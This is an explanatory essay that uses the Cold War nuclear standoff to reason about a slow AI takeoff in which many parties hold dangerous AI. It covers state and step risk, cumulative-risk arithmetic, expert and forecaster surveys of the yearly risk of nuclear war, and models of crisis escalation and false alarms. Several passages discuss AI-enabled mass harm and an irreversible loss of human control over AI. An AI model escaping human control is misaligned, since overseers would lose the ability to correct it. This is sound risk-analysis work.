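# The Cold War nuclear standoff as a model for a long period of widely held dangerous AI

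## State risk and the nuclear standoff as an example of it

In the Cold War nuclear standoff, the United States and the Soviet Union each came to hold enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, but neither fired one at the other. The standoff ran from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the weapons remained afterward. Some people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence treat it as a model because AI may put the world in a similar position. If AI improves gradually, many parties could hold dangerous AI for years. Dangerous AI here means AI that could cause mass harm by itself or give its holder the means to do so, for example through cyberattack or biological weapons. A holder is any state, company, group or person able to use the capability at will. How dangerous would such a period be if no catastrophe had happened yet?

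Assessing the risk of a long period of widely held dangerous AI requires estimating the chance of a catastrophe in a given year and the chance of at least one over the whole period. We can't estimate either by counting past AI catastrophes, because there have been none on that scale. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on threats to humanity's future, told the interviewer Andy Fitch that establishing a one per cent chance from experience might take a thousand opportunities, about ten of them with bad outcomes. For catastrophes that allow no second try, he said, people have to use evidential probabilities, which are judgments based on the best available evidence and some induction. The eight decades since 1945 are the best-documented case of people living under a risk of this kind.

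### State risks and step risks

The comparison rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, from chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, so it adds up with the time spent there. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is a further year in which it could happen. Bostrom's example on a smaller scale is a soldier who keeps his head above the parapet within range of a sniper. He also classed nuclear war as a state risk, because the cumulative chance of a thermonuclear war grows the longer the world consists of rival states with no authority over them.

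A step risk comes from passing from one condition to another, and does not mainly depend on how long the passage takes. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Preparation can reduce the danger, and it ends once you are across. Ord makes the same distinction in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on risks to humanity's survival, but calls step risks "transition risks".

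### Why a slow takeoff adds a state risk

Writers on AI usually class the building of a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, as a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the danger as a single spike during or just after the system's creation that does not keep accumulating. The reasoning is that a superintelligence that does what its makers want can then protect people from other threats, while one that does not will quickly cause a catastrophe. This view treats AI catastrophe as one abrupt event, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) labels "decisive" and finds in both Bostrom and Ord.

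Bostrom wrote that creating superintelligence might be a step risk if the takeoff is fast, and that it may then matter little whether the takeoff lasts twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. A slow takeoff, in which AI passes from harmful to overwhelming capability over years, does not meet this condition. During those years, AI could already do mass harm but could not yet end the danger. On any day, a holder might attack with it or lose control of it, and more holders would mean more places where this could start. Getting through 2030 would not remove the danger in 2031. This is a state risk, like the risk from asteroids, and it adds to whatever step risk lies at the end of the period.

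*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) puts both kinds of risk into one model. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the hazard rate is the probability of losing control in a particular month if people have kept it until then. State hazard accrues for every month in which an AI model of a given capability exists, and step hazard accrues for every unit of capability gained. If developers spread the same gains over more months, they add state hazard without changing the step hazard. If they pause, step hazard stops accruing but state hazard continues to accrue.

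As an invented example, suppose the whole climb has a step hazard of 0.10 and each month of it adds a state hazard of 0.005. The total hazard is then 0.16 for a one-year climb and 0.40 for a five-year climb. The paper converts a total hazard H into a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−H), which gives about 15% for the one-year climb and 33% for the five-year climb. State hazard makes up under half of the total over one year and three-quarters over five.

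This arithmetic holds the step hazard fixed, so it leaves out anything useful that people do with the extra time. They may get better at making AI safe, and they may also become more frightened of it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord argues that gradual progress would make the threat visible, so that leaders could look at what existing systems can do instead of extrapolating. Whether a state risk is a reason to hurry depends on how these effects balance and on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive and finds that moving quickly is often best.

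In a state risk, the cumulative probability of catastrophe grows over time, but there may be no harm at all until the catastrophe happens, which is why a long quiet period is so hard to interpret. State risk is easy to confuse with the "accumulative" path to catastrophe that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* also describes, in which many smaller AI harms build up until society passes a critical threshold.

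### The standoff from 1945 to the present

In July 1945 the United States tested an atomic bomb in New Mexico. In August it dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since.

The American monopoly lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964) followed. Both superpowers later built hydrogen bombs, which can release hundreds of times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and missiles that could carry them between continents in about half an hour. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967. The Soviet one kept growing until the mid-1980s, when the world total was around 70,000.

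Both governments relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by credibly threatening to retaliate. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. Both sides therefore put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines that were hard to find.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reduces the logic to a line of algebra. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can answer, V the value of success to the attacker, D the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I a cost it pays in any case. Attacking pays only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is above zero, so V has to exceed

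(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker with an even chance of disarming the enemy needs a prize worth more than 102, and an attacker with a one in a hundred chance needs a prize worth more than 10,000. Weapons that are more destructive or harder to find raise this threshold. A technology that lets one side disarm the other lowers it, and the threatened side may then prefer to strike before the technology is ready. In the July 2026 interview, Ord expects China to face that temptation if the United States comes close to an AI that could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent.

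The algebra covers only a government deciding whether to attack. It leaves out wars that begin with a false alarm or with an officer who has lost contact with his superiors. Much of the worry about the Cold War concerns those cases.

The rivalry eased in the late 1980s. The two superpowers agreed in 1987 to scrap their land-based intermediate-range missiles and in 1991 to cut their long-range arsenals, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. The state risk did not end in 1991, however. The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and Russia and the United States own close to nine-tenths of them. Nine states have the weapons: those two, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal. Nuclear tension rose again after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord lists this among the ways the risks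 have changed since he wrote his book.

### How a yearly risk adds up

The yearly risk, p, is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p. To get through T years the world has to get through each of them in turn, which has probability (1 − p)^T. The cumulative risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens at least once in that time, is the remainder:

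cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^T

The Cold War lasted roughly forty-five years. The table also includes ten years, a plausible length for a slow takeoff, and eighty years, roughly the time since Hiroshima.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 45 years | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 20% | 33% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 36% | 55% |
| 2% | 18% | 60% | 80% |

When the total risk is small, it is close to p times T. A yearly risk of 0.1% over 45 years gives a total of 4.4%, and multiplying gives 4.5%. At 2% a year, multiplying gives 90%, but the true total is 60%, because each year's risk applies only if the world has reached that year intact. A yearly risk of 1%, which many people find tolerable, adds up to more than one chance in three over the length of the Cold War. Experts and forecasters disagree about the yearly risk of nuclear war by enough to move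 the total several rows up or down this table.

Part of that disagreement is about what they are estimating. "Nuclear war" can mean any nuclear attack by one state on another, a full-scale exchange, or a war that kills more than a stated number of people. The yearly risk of any nuclear attack is at least as high as that of a full-scale exchange, so an estimate is of little use unless it defines the event.

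This simple formula is correct only if the rate is constant, which is nearly true for asteroids. *Stable and Unstable Risks* contrasts them with large-scale nuclear war, whose likelihood changes with geopolitical circumstances that are hard to predict. October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, was surely more dangerous than an ordinary month in the 1970s. This variation need not change the cumulative risk much. Over 45 years, 44 quiet years at 0.2% and one crisis year at 10% give a cumulative risk of 17.6%, while a constant rate with the same average, about 0.42%, gives 17.2%. But variation makes the rate harder to estimate. An observer who saw only the quiet years would estimate a rate of 0.2% and a cumulative risk of 9%, about half the true figure. With AI, capabilities and the number of holders are both changing, so one year's rate may be a bad guide to the next. *Risk Ceilings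 and Development Deadlines* adds up a separate hazard for each month, which allows for a changing rate, provided that somebody can say how it changes.

The other assumption is that the years are independent, so a safe year gives no information about the next. This fails when p is uncertain. Suppose the yearly risk is either 0.1% or 2%, with even odds. The cumulative risk over 45 years is the average of 4.4% and 60%, or 32%. Averaging the rates first, to 1.05%, and then applying the formula gives 38%. This is too high because all 45 years share one unknown rate, and every safe year makes the lower rate more likely. Years can also affect each other directly. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications line in 1963, the year after the missile crisis, presumably because the crisis had scared them.

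### What carries over to AI

People who reason about a slow takeoff borrow three things from the nuclear case: a yearly risk, a record of near misses, and a small number of holders. Deterrence is much harder to apply to AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) has no equivalent of a second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain.

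The yearly risk is useful mainly as a unit. With it, someone can say that a year with widely held dangerous AI would be as risky as a year of the Cold War, or five times as risky, and work out the risk over a decade. If the nuclear risk was 1% a year, for instance, a risk five times as high would come to about 40% over ten years.

A near miss is an event that could have led to a nuclear attack, or to an AI catastrophe, but did not. *The Precipice* opens with one from October 1962, when an American warship dropped depth charges as warning shots around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of radio contact for days and did not know whether war had begun. Such episodes matter because the absence of nuclear war since 1945 fits a very low yearly risk and a fairly high one almost equally well.

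Few governments hold nuclear weapons because the weapons need fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that only a large industrial effort can produce. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the rare materials and complex infrastructure of nuclear fission with AI models, which spread cheaply once somebody releases their weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. Any yearly risk estimated from the nuclear record therefore applies to a world with between two and nine holders, all of them governments.

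## What experts and forecasters say the yearly risk is

At least five times since 1997, researchers have asked people who study nuclear war to estimate its yearly risk. The typical answers range from about 0.05% to more than 2%. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but much of it comes from the questions, which covered events ranging from a single explosion to the death of a tenth of humanity.

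### The largest survey

The most thorough study of the risk is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), written for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The participants were 110 experts, 41 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. Each expert had at least five years of work relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a graduate degree. Participants estimated the probability that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

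The median expert answered 5%, the median superforecaster 1% and the median member of the public 10%. The experts and superforecasters answered in the spring of 2024, so their forecasts cover about 21 years. Solving the cumulative risk formula for the yearly risk, p, gives for the median expert:

p = 1 − 0.95^(1/21) ≈ 0.0024

That is about 0.25% a year, or one chance in 400. The same calculation gives about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, for the superforecasters (using 0.99) and 0.5% for the public (using 0.90).

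A yearly risk of 0.25% would add up to about 11% over the 45 years of the Cold War, and 0.05% to about 2%. However, the participants were forecasting the years up to 2045, so estimating the Cold War's yearly risk from their forecasts also requires a judgement about how much more dangerous the Cold War was.

The experts also disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%, or 0.05% to 1% a year. A quarter of the experts therefore gave a risk no higher than the median superforecaster's, and another quarter gave a yearly risk at least four times the expert median. Those with high forecasts pointed to tension between nuclear powers, new military technology and the decay of arms control treaties. Those with low forecasts pointed to the absence of nuclear use since 1945 and the deterrent effect of retaliation. Some added that killing 10 million people would take an extensive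 exchange aimed at major cities.

Williams and colleagues also asked how the forecasts would change if certain events occurred by 2030. Fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people, which the median expert gave a 5% chance, would triple the median expert's forecast. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, given a 25% chance, would roughly double it. An accidental nuclear explosion would not change the median forecast, and about 15% of participants would lower theirs because they thought the shock might push governments to reduce the danger. Participants therefore thought the yearly risk depends on events, and the constant rate in the conversion is only an average.

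Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few experts came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would start. The public sample came from people who had joined earlier studies through Facebook advertisements aimed at those interested in world news, so it represents Americans in general poorly.

### Earlier surveys

The oldest forecasts come from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe two small panels, from 1988 and 1997. The 13 people in the first panel forecast only which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. In 1997 Tetlock asked 34 people, 11 of them specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation, how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear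 weapon in combat, against a military or civilian target. The specialists' average answers were 5% within 10 years, 11% within 25, 29% within 50 and 40% within 100. The other 23 people gave 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%. (Williams and colleagues list the 50-year figures as medians from both panels, but they are means, and from 1997 alone.)

Converted to yearly rates, the specialists' forecasts stay fairly steady at 0.5% to 0.7%, while the others' forecasts fall from 1.4% for a 10-year period to 0.5% for a 100-year period. Some of that fall comes from averaging over people who hold different rates, as in the earlier example with rates of 0.1% and 2%. Tetlock and colleagues also found, in forecasts on other subjects, that people tend to raise their estimates too little as the period lengthens. A yearly risk taken from a survey therefore depends partly on how many years the question covered.

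*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) produced some of the highest figures. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked specialists in nonproliferation and national security for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world in the next ten years. The median of the 79 responses was 20%, or 2.2% a year, though news reports led with the mean of 29%. The question covered terrorists as well as states, and the survey came less than four years after the attacks of September 2001, when many American analysts thought a terrorist bomb likely. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 10% to 20% a year.

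The ten years ended in 2015 without an attack. That is consistent with the median answer of 20%, which implied an 80% chance of no attack. Answers ranged from 0 to 100%, and the outcome proved the answers of 100% wrong.

In 2015 the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, polled 50 people, including academics, former senior officers and private analysts of political risk. PS21 (2015) reported that 52% of them expected the risk of nuclear conflict between great powers to grow over the next decade. Respondents also estimated the chance that a nuclear conflict would kill more people than the Second World War (roughly 80 million) within 25 years. Williams and colleagues give the median estimate as 5% in their text but 6.8% in their table, which also changes the deadline to 2030 and gives a yearly risk of 0.45%. The confusion probably began in the original report, where the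 labels "mean" and "median" seem to be swapped in most rows. The report states that the medians were mostly lower than the means, but its columns show the opposite, and the round numbers typical of medians appear under "mean". If the labels are swapped, the median is 5% and the mean 6.8%, or about 0.2% and 0.3% a year over 25 years, both well below 0.45%.

The fourth survey was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them. The main nuclear question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance of this by 2030, 1.8% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The median nuclear expert gave 1%, 3.4% and 8%, but there were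 only about a dozen nuclear experts. Each group's forecasts convert to nearly the same yearly risk at all three deadlines, about 0.05% to 0.06% for the superforecasters and 0.11% to 0.12% for the experts.

The table puts the surveys together. The forecasts are medians except where marked.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Period | Forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues, 1997 panel | 11 specialists | Any use in combat | 25 years | 11% (mean) | 0.5% |
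| Same | 11 specialists | Same | 50 years | 29% (mean) | 0.7% |
| Lugar, 2005 | 79 specialists | Any attack with a nuclear explosion | 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015 | 50 specialists | More deaths than the Second World War | 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 37 superforecasters | One weapon use killing over 1,000 | To end of 2030 | 4% | 0.5% |
| Same | 88 superforecasters | Over 10% of humanity killed | To end of 2030 | 0.5% | 0.06% |
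| Same | 13 nuclear experts | Same | To end of 2030 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 110 experts | Over 10 million killed | By 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Same | 41 superforecasters | Same | By 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Same | 401 members of the public | Same | By 2045 | 10% | 0.5% |

### How much depends on the event

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' estimates depended heavily on how the event was defined. For the same deadline, they put the chance of a weapon being used and killing more than 1,000 people at 4%, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 0.5%. Only 37 answered the first question and 88 the second, but they probably did think the larger event was about eight times less likely.

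The estimates differ in large part because they cover different events. Lugar's 2.2% a year is nearly forty times the superforecasters' 0.06% for the death of a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' figure for any nuclear use that kills over 1,000 people is 0.5%. Lugar's figure is still between four and five times that, because different people answered at different times and his wording also covered smaller attacks.

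Definitions don't fully explain why these forecasts differ. The 10 million threshold should get a higher forecast than the tournament's 800 million. Experts did give it a higher one, about 0.25% a year against 0.1%, but superforecasters gave both about 0.05% a year. The two sets of forecasts came from different people, and the tournament ended in October 2022, when fear of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine was unusually high, so the risk may have looked lower by 2024. In 2022 the public hardly distinguished between the two events, giving the smaller a 7% chance by 2030 and the larger 4%.

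An AI catastrophe that kills a few thousand people should be compared with nuclear risk estimates of around 0.5% to 2% a year, and one that kills tens of millions with estimates of 0.05% to 0.25%. If the AI and nuclear estimates use different death thresholds, the comparison may be wrong by a factor of ten, apart from any error in the AI estimate.

### How old long-range forecasts turned out

Forecasts of nuclear war are almost impossible to check, but forecasts of related events are easier. By 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could score the forecasts their panels made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The panels had estimated how likely each of about twenty countries and groups was to declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. Three did: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The 1997 panel also forecast forty possible border changes and secessions,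 nine of which happened within 25 years.

The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 90% forecast of an event that never happens scores 0.81. On proliferation, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. When specialists put an event above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. The specialists also beat a rule of always forecasting the rate at which such events turned out to occur, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092).

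So some people could forecast nuclear proliferation 25 years ahead, but the researchers stress that this result is weaker than it sounds. The 1988 panel had only 4 proliferation specialists, and the 1997 panel had 11. The answer scale moved in steps of ten points, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers describe the exercise as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Proliferation also has warning signs that specialists can learn to recognise years in advance, in reactors, enrichment plants and weapons programmes. It is much less clear what the warning signs would be for a war that might start with a false alarm.

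The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war show how hard it is to judge forecasters' skill. Specialists gave lower probabilities than the other forecasters for the first 25 years and scored better because no war occurred. But the lowest forecast always scores best when the event doesn't happen. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). We can't tell from one outcome whether they understood the risk better or were merely less worried about it. For the periods still running, to 2047 and 2097, the two groups' forecasts are nearly identical, so even a proven difference in skill would not narrow the estimates.

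People's views of deterrence did predict their forecasts of war. Those who thought deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities at every time horizon, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.77 in absolute value. This suggests that much of the disagreement over the yearly risk reflects an old argument about whether deterrence works.

### Intuition in numerical form

The most quoted estimate is probably John F. Kennedy's, for the Cuban missile crisis. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote in 1988 that the chance of nuclear war had been at most one in a hundred. If the crisis had been the only risk of war in 45 years of Cold War, Kennedy's odds would average 0.9% to 1.5% a year, and Bundy's at most about 0.02%.

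Kennedy and Bundy both took part in the deliberations during the crisis and had nearly the same information. Kennedy estimated the chance of war and Bundy the chance of nuclear war, which explains some of the difference between their estimates. But *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021) argues that a conventional war over Cuba or Berlin would very likely have turned nuclear. If so, most of the difference is a disagreement about the same event.

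James Scouras, a nuclear analyst at Johns Hopkins University, considers this typical. He collected individual estimates of the risk of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism and concluded that they are of doubtful validity, because they differ widely and rest on intuition or very simple analysis. He noticed that the subjective estimates cluster at 1% and 50%, which people tend to use to mean "unlikely" and "who knows". Lugar's survey has a similar bump between 50% and 59%. Nobody recorded its respondents' assumptions or reasons, and each was an expert in only part of what the question involved. Scouras adds that most of them must have been wrong, since the true probability can have only one value. On this view, percentages make guesses look like measurements, and averaging eighty guesses does not solve the problem.

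*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a later paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, suggests even wider disagreement. Thirty-six nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters considered hypothetical crises set in 2029, each of which began with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of moving from each stage of escalation to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis involving China, their implied probabilities of that final stage differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis were repeated every second, one participant's figures implied an all-out war after about eleven seconds, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

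Multiplying probabilities explains part of this. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance ends up at one in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1% chance ends up at one in ten billion, so a tenfold disagreement at each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement at the end. The participants' numbers also conflicted with their comments. Most stressed how hard it was to predict the course of a crisis, yet their figures implied, on average, that a single route would account for 70% to 75% of the risk of all-out war. They disagreed about which route. This supports Scouras, at least for chains of conditional probabilities, which many of the specialists had never had to produce.

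Forecasters reply, first, that describing risks in words instead of numbers is worse. Williams and colleagues recall that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success but described this to Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as favourable. They also cite a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Another 2018 study found that precise forecasts became less accurate when the researchers rounded them into broad ranges, so the extra precision was informative.

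Carnegie's researchers say governments act on such odds anyway. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence in the autumn of 2022 put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson, and Washington began a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against it. The researchers argue that the huge spread in their own study comes from ignorance about escalation, which would exist even if nobody estimated the odds. They advise forecasters to give at most one significant figure and to state the uncertainty.

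These replies make a good case for writing the numbers down, but they don't show that anyone can tell a yearly risk of 0.25% from one of 0.05%. Williams and colleagues concede that most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within one to six months. At 0.25% a year, a catastrophe would happen about once in 400 years, so the record of outcomes won't settle whether the experts or the superforecasters were closer. Agreement among forecasters is some evidence of accuracy, and the Forecasting Research Institute found less disagreement about nuclear risk than about AI risk in its 2022 tournament, despite the differences described above.

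The forecasts can be partly checked against events short of catastrophe. Williams and colleagues included questions about events such as nuclear tests and fighting between nuclear-armed states, which resolve in 2026 and 2030. They also asked each participant to predict what the median expert would say, because earlier research found that forecasts scored on such predictions can be as accurate as forecasts scored against real outcomes. If the people who do well on the 2026 and 2030 questions gave systematically higher or lower forecasts for 2045, that would be a reason to move the estimate toward theirs.

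## Scenario models of nuclear war

A scenario model estimates the yearly risk of nuclear war from a specific sequence of steps that leads to it, whereas someone answering a survey can put the risk at 1% without having any particular war in mind. Each step is given a number, and the numbers are multiplied. The first is how many times a year something happens that could start the sequence. Each later number is a conditional probability, the chance that the next step follows if all the earlier ones have happened. The product is the expected number of catastrophes per year, which is almost the same as the yearly risk when it is small.

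Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, where the accident they fear most may never have happened. Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer, has long argued for applying it to nuclear war. His book chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, from about 2021, explains the method with the Concorde airliner. No Concorde had killed anyone before July 2000. That month, a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. But Concorde tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. The first two steps of the accident had therefore happened repeatedly, and analysts could have estimated the probability of the other two from fires on other aircraft.

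Nuclear war since 1945 is similar in that some of the early steps have happened and the last ones have not.

### From a crisis to a full-scale war

Hellman's 2008 article, *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, modelled a single path, in which a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis ends in a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, write his model as one equation:

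yearly rate of war = λ × P1 × P2 × P3

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λ: events that could set off a major crisis | 0.06 a year | Three in 50 years |
| P1: such an event becomes a major crisis | 1/3 | One of the three did |
| P2: the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgement |
| P3: that use escalates to full-scale war | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgement |

The first two steps multiply to 0.02 a year, or one major crisis every 50 years. With the low values for the last two steps, the rate of war is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year. With the high values, it is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year. Over the 45 years of the Cold War, the cumulative risk would be about 1% at the low rate and 20% at the high rate. The model leaves out every other way a nuclear war could start, so even if its numbers were right, it would give only part of the total risk.

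The three starting events were the missile crisis, a threat by Ronald Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and NATO's missile defence system in Eastern Europe. Baum and colleagues object that with slightly different luck there could have been one such event or five, and that Hellman should have used ranges for the first two steps as well. But the number of starting events doesn't affect his result. Three events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, give 3/50 × 1/3 = 1/50 a year. Counting six events would have doubled the rate of starting events and halved the share that became crises.

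There was one major crisis in 50 years, which is very little data for estimating an annual rate. The standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.05% to 11%. The half of the model based on data is therefore no more reliable than the half based on judgement.

No crisis since 1945 has led to the use of a nuclear weapon, so the last two steps have no historical frequency. Together, Hellman's ranges for these steps give a 1% to 25% chance that a crisis like Cuba would end in full-scale war. The low end is Bundy's figure for the missile crisis, and the high end is not far below the lowest of Kennedy's odds. The model doesn't settle the disagreement between Bundy and Kennedy, but someone who thinks Hellman's answer is too high can use it to specify whether they doubt that leaders in a crisis would use one weapon, or that one weapon would lead to thousands.

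In the later chapter, Hellman suggests filling such gaps with evidence from related events. During a standoff at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. Since one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, Hellman offers 50% as a first rough estimate of the chance that an officer in the British general's position would have obeyed. This is based on only two people, and he says further analysis would have to estimate how likely obeying was to lead to fighting. He writes that war games that ended in nuclear war could also help if governments declassified more of them.

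### Hellman's simpler estimate

Hellman no longer uses the chain for his main estimate. RAND, an American research institute, observed in a 2016 report on inadvertent nuclear war that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing that risk. Congress later ordered a study of the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, which was assigned to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) advised those running the study to begin with an order-of-magnitude estimate.

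He estimates the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% by ruling out 10% and 0.1%. At 10%, the chance of getting through 60 years without such a war would be 0.9^60, or less than one in 500, so that figure is almost surely too high. At 0.1%, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war, which he finds too optimistic. By 1% he means anything from roughly 0.3% to 3%. The chapter from about 2021 gives the same figure and adds that a child born now, with a life expectancy of 85 years, would have a worse than even chance of avoiding nuclear war.

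Only the upper limit follows from the arithmetic, because sixty years without nuclear war are more likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% (a 94% chance) than if it is 1% (55%). Hellman rejects the lower figure because of what he knows about how deterrence could fail. He also reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he has informally polled over ten years agreed that 0.1% seemed too low. That poll measured intuitions, but he says a more formal one in 2018 found similar results. In the 2024 survey, the median expert's forecast for more than 10 million nuclear deaths was also over 0.1% a year, but the median superforecaster's was about 0.05%, and both were below Hellman's range.

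Hellman credits James Scouras, who doubts that individual estimates are valid, with persuading him that the simpler argument was more appropriate. Scouras had also warned him that a full risk analysis would need great care to keep biases out of the conclusion. Hellman still recommends a full analysis for finding ways to reduce the risk.

### Wars that begin with a false alarm

In Hellman's chain, the leaders know that nobody has attacked them yet. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) instead models American or Russian leaders who mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is retaliation.

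The American warning system has three stages, and in the model Russia's works in much the same way. When one sensor system picks up a possible missile, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to check the report. If a second kind of sensor confirms it, such as radar after a satellite, officers call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they then have high confidence that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who has to decide, before the incoming warheads could prevent a coordinated response, whether to launch.

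Public figures for the first two stages cover 1977 to 1983. In those years the system produced 999 first-stage alarms, between 43 and 255 a year, and six second-stage alarms. No American alarm is publicly known to have reached the third stage. Barrett and colleagues count one Russian alarm that did, set off by a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

A false alarm can lead to war in two ways. The first can happen at any time and has three stages: two kinds of sensor agree, officers find the evidence convincing, and a leader decides to launch. The second can happen only in a crisis, because American warning officers treated political tension as evidence, with about the same weight as a satellite or a radar. A single alarm can then be enough if operators fail to explain it before the time for a decision runs out.

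Barrett and colleagues calculate the chance of that failure by assuming that the time needed to explain an alarm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of y minutes. The chance that an alarm is still unexplained after w minutes is then

e^(−w/y)

The model's most likely value for y, the average time needed to resolve an alarm, is 3.5 minutes. Russian leaders who believe that an intercontinental missile is on its way typically have 16 minutes to decide in a crisis, and the chance that the alarm is still unresolved by then is 1%. If the missile seems to come from a submarine near the coast, they have a minute at most, and the chance is at least 75%. If both countries had first-stage alarms at the average US rate of 1977 to 1983, a three-week crisis would produce about 16 in total.

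The last step is the leader's decision, and here the model has almost nothing to go on. Barrett and colleagues use a standard formula for events that have never happened. If leaders have faced a false alarm n times and have never launched, the probability p that they launch the next time has the density

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n

The average of this distribution is 1/(n + 2). The model counts no cases of alarms in a crisis, so n is 0, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the average is 50%. It counts one alarm in a calm period, the Norwegian rocket, so n is 1 and the average is a third. The model therefore assumes that a president who receives a convincing false alarm in a crisis is as likely to launch as not. This assumption reflects a lack of evidence rather than any observed behavior by leaders.

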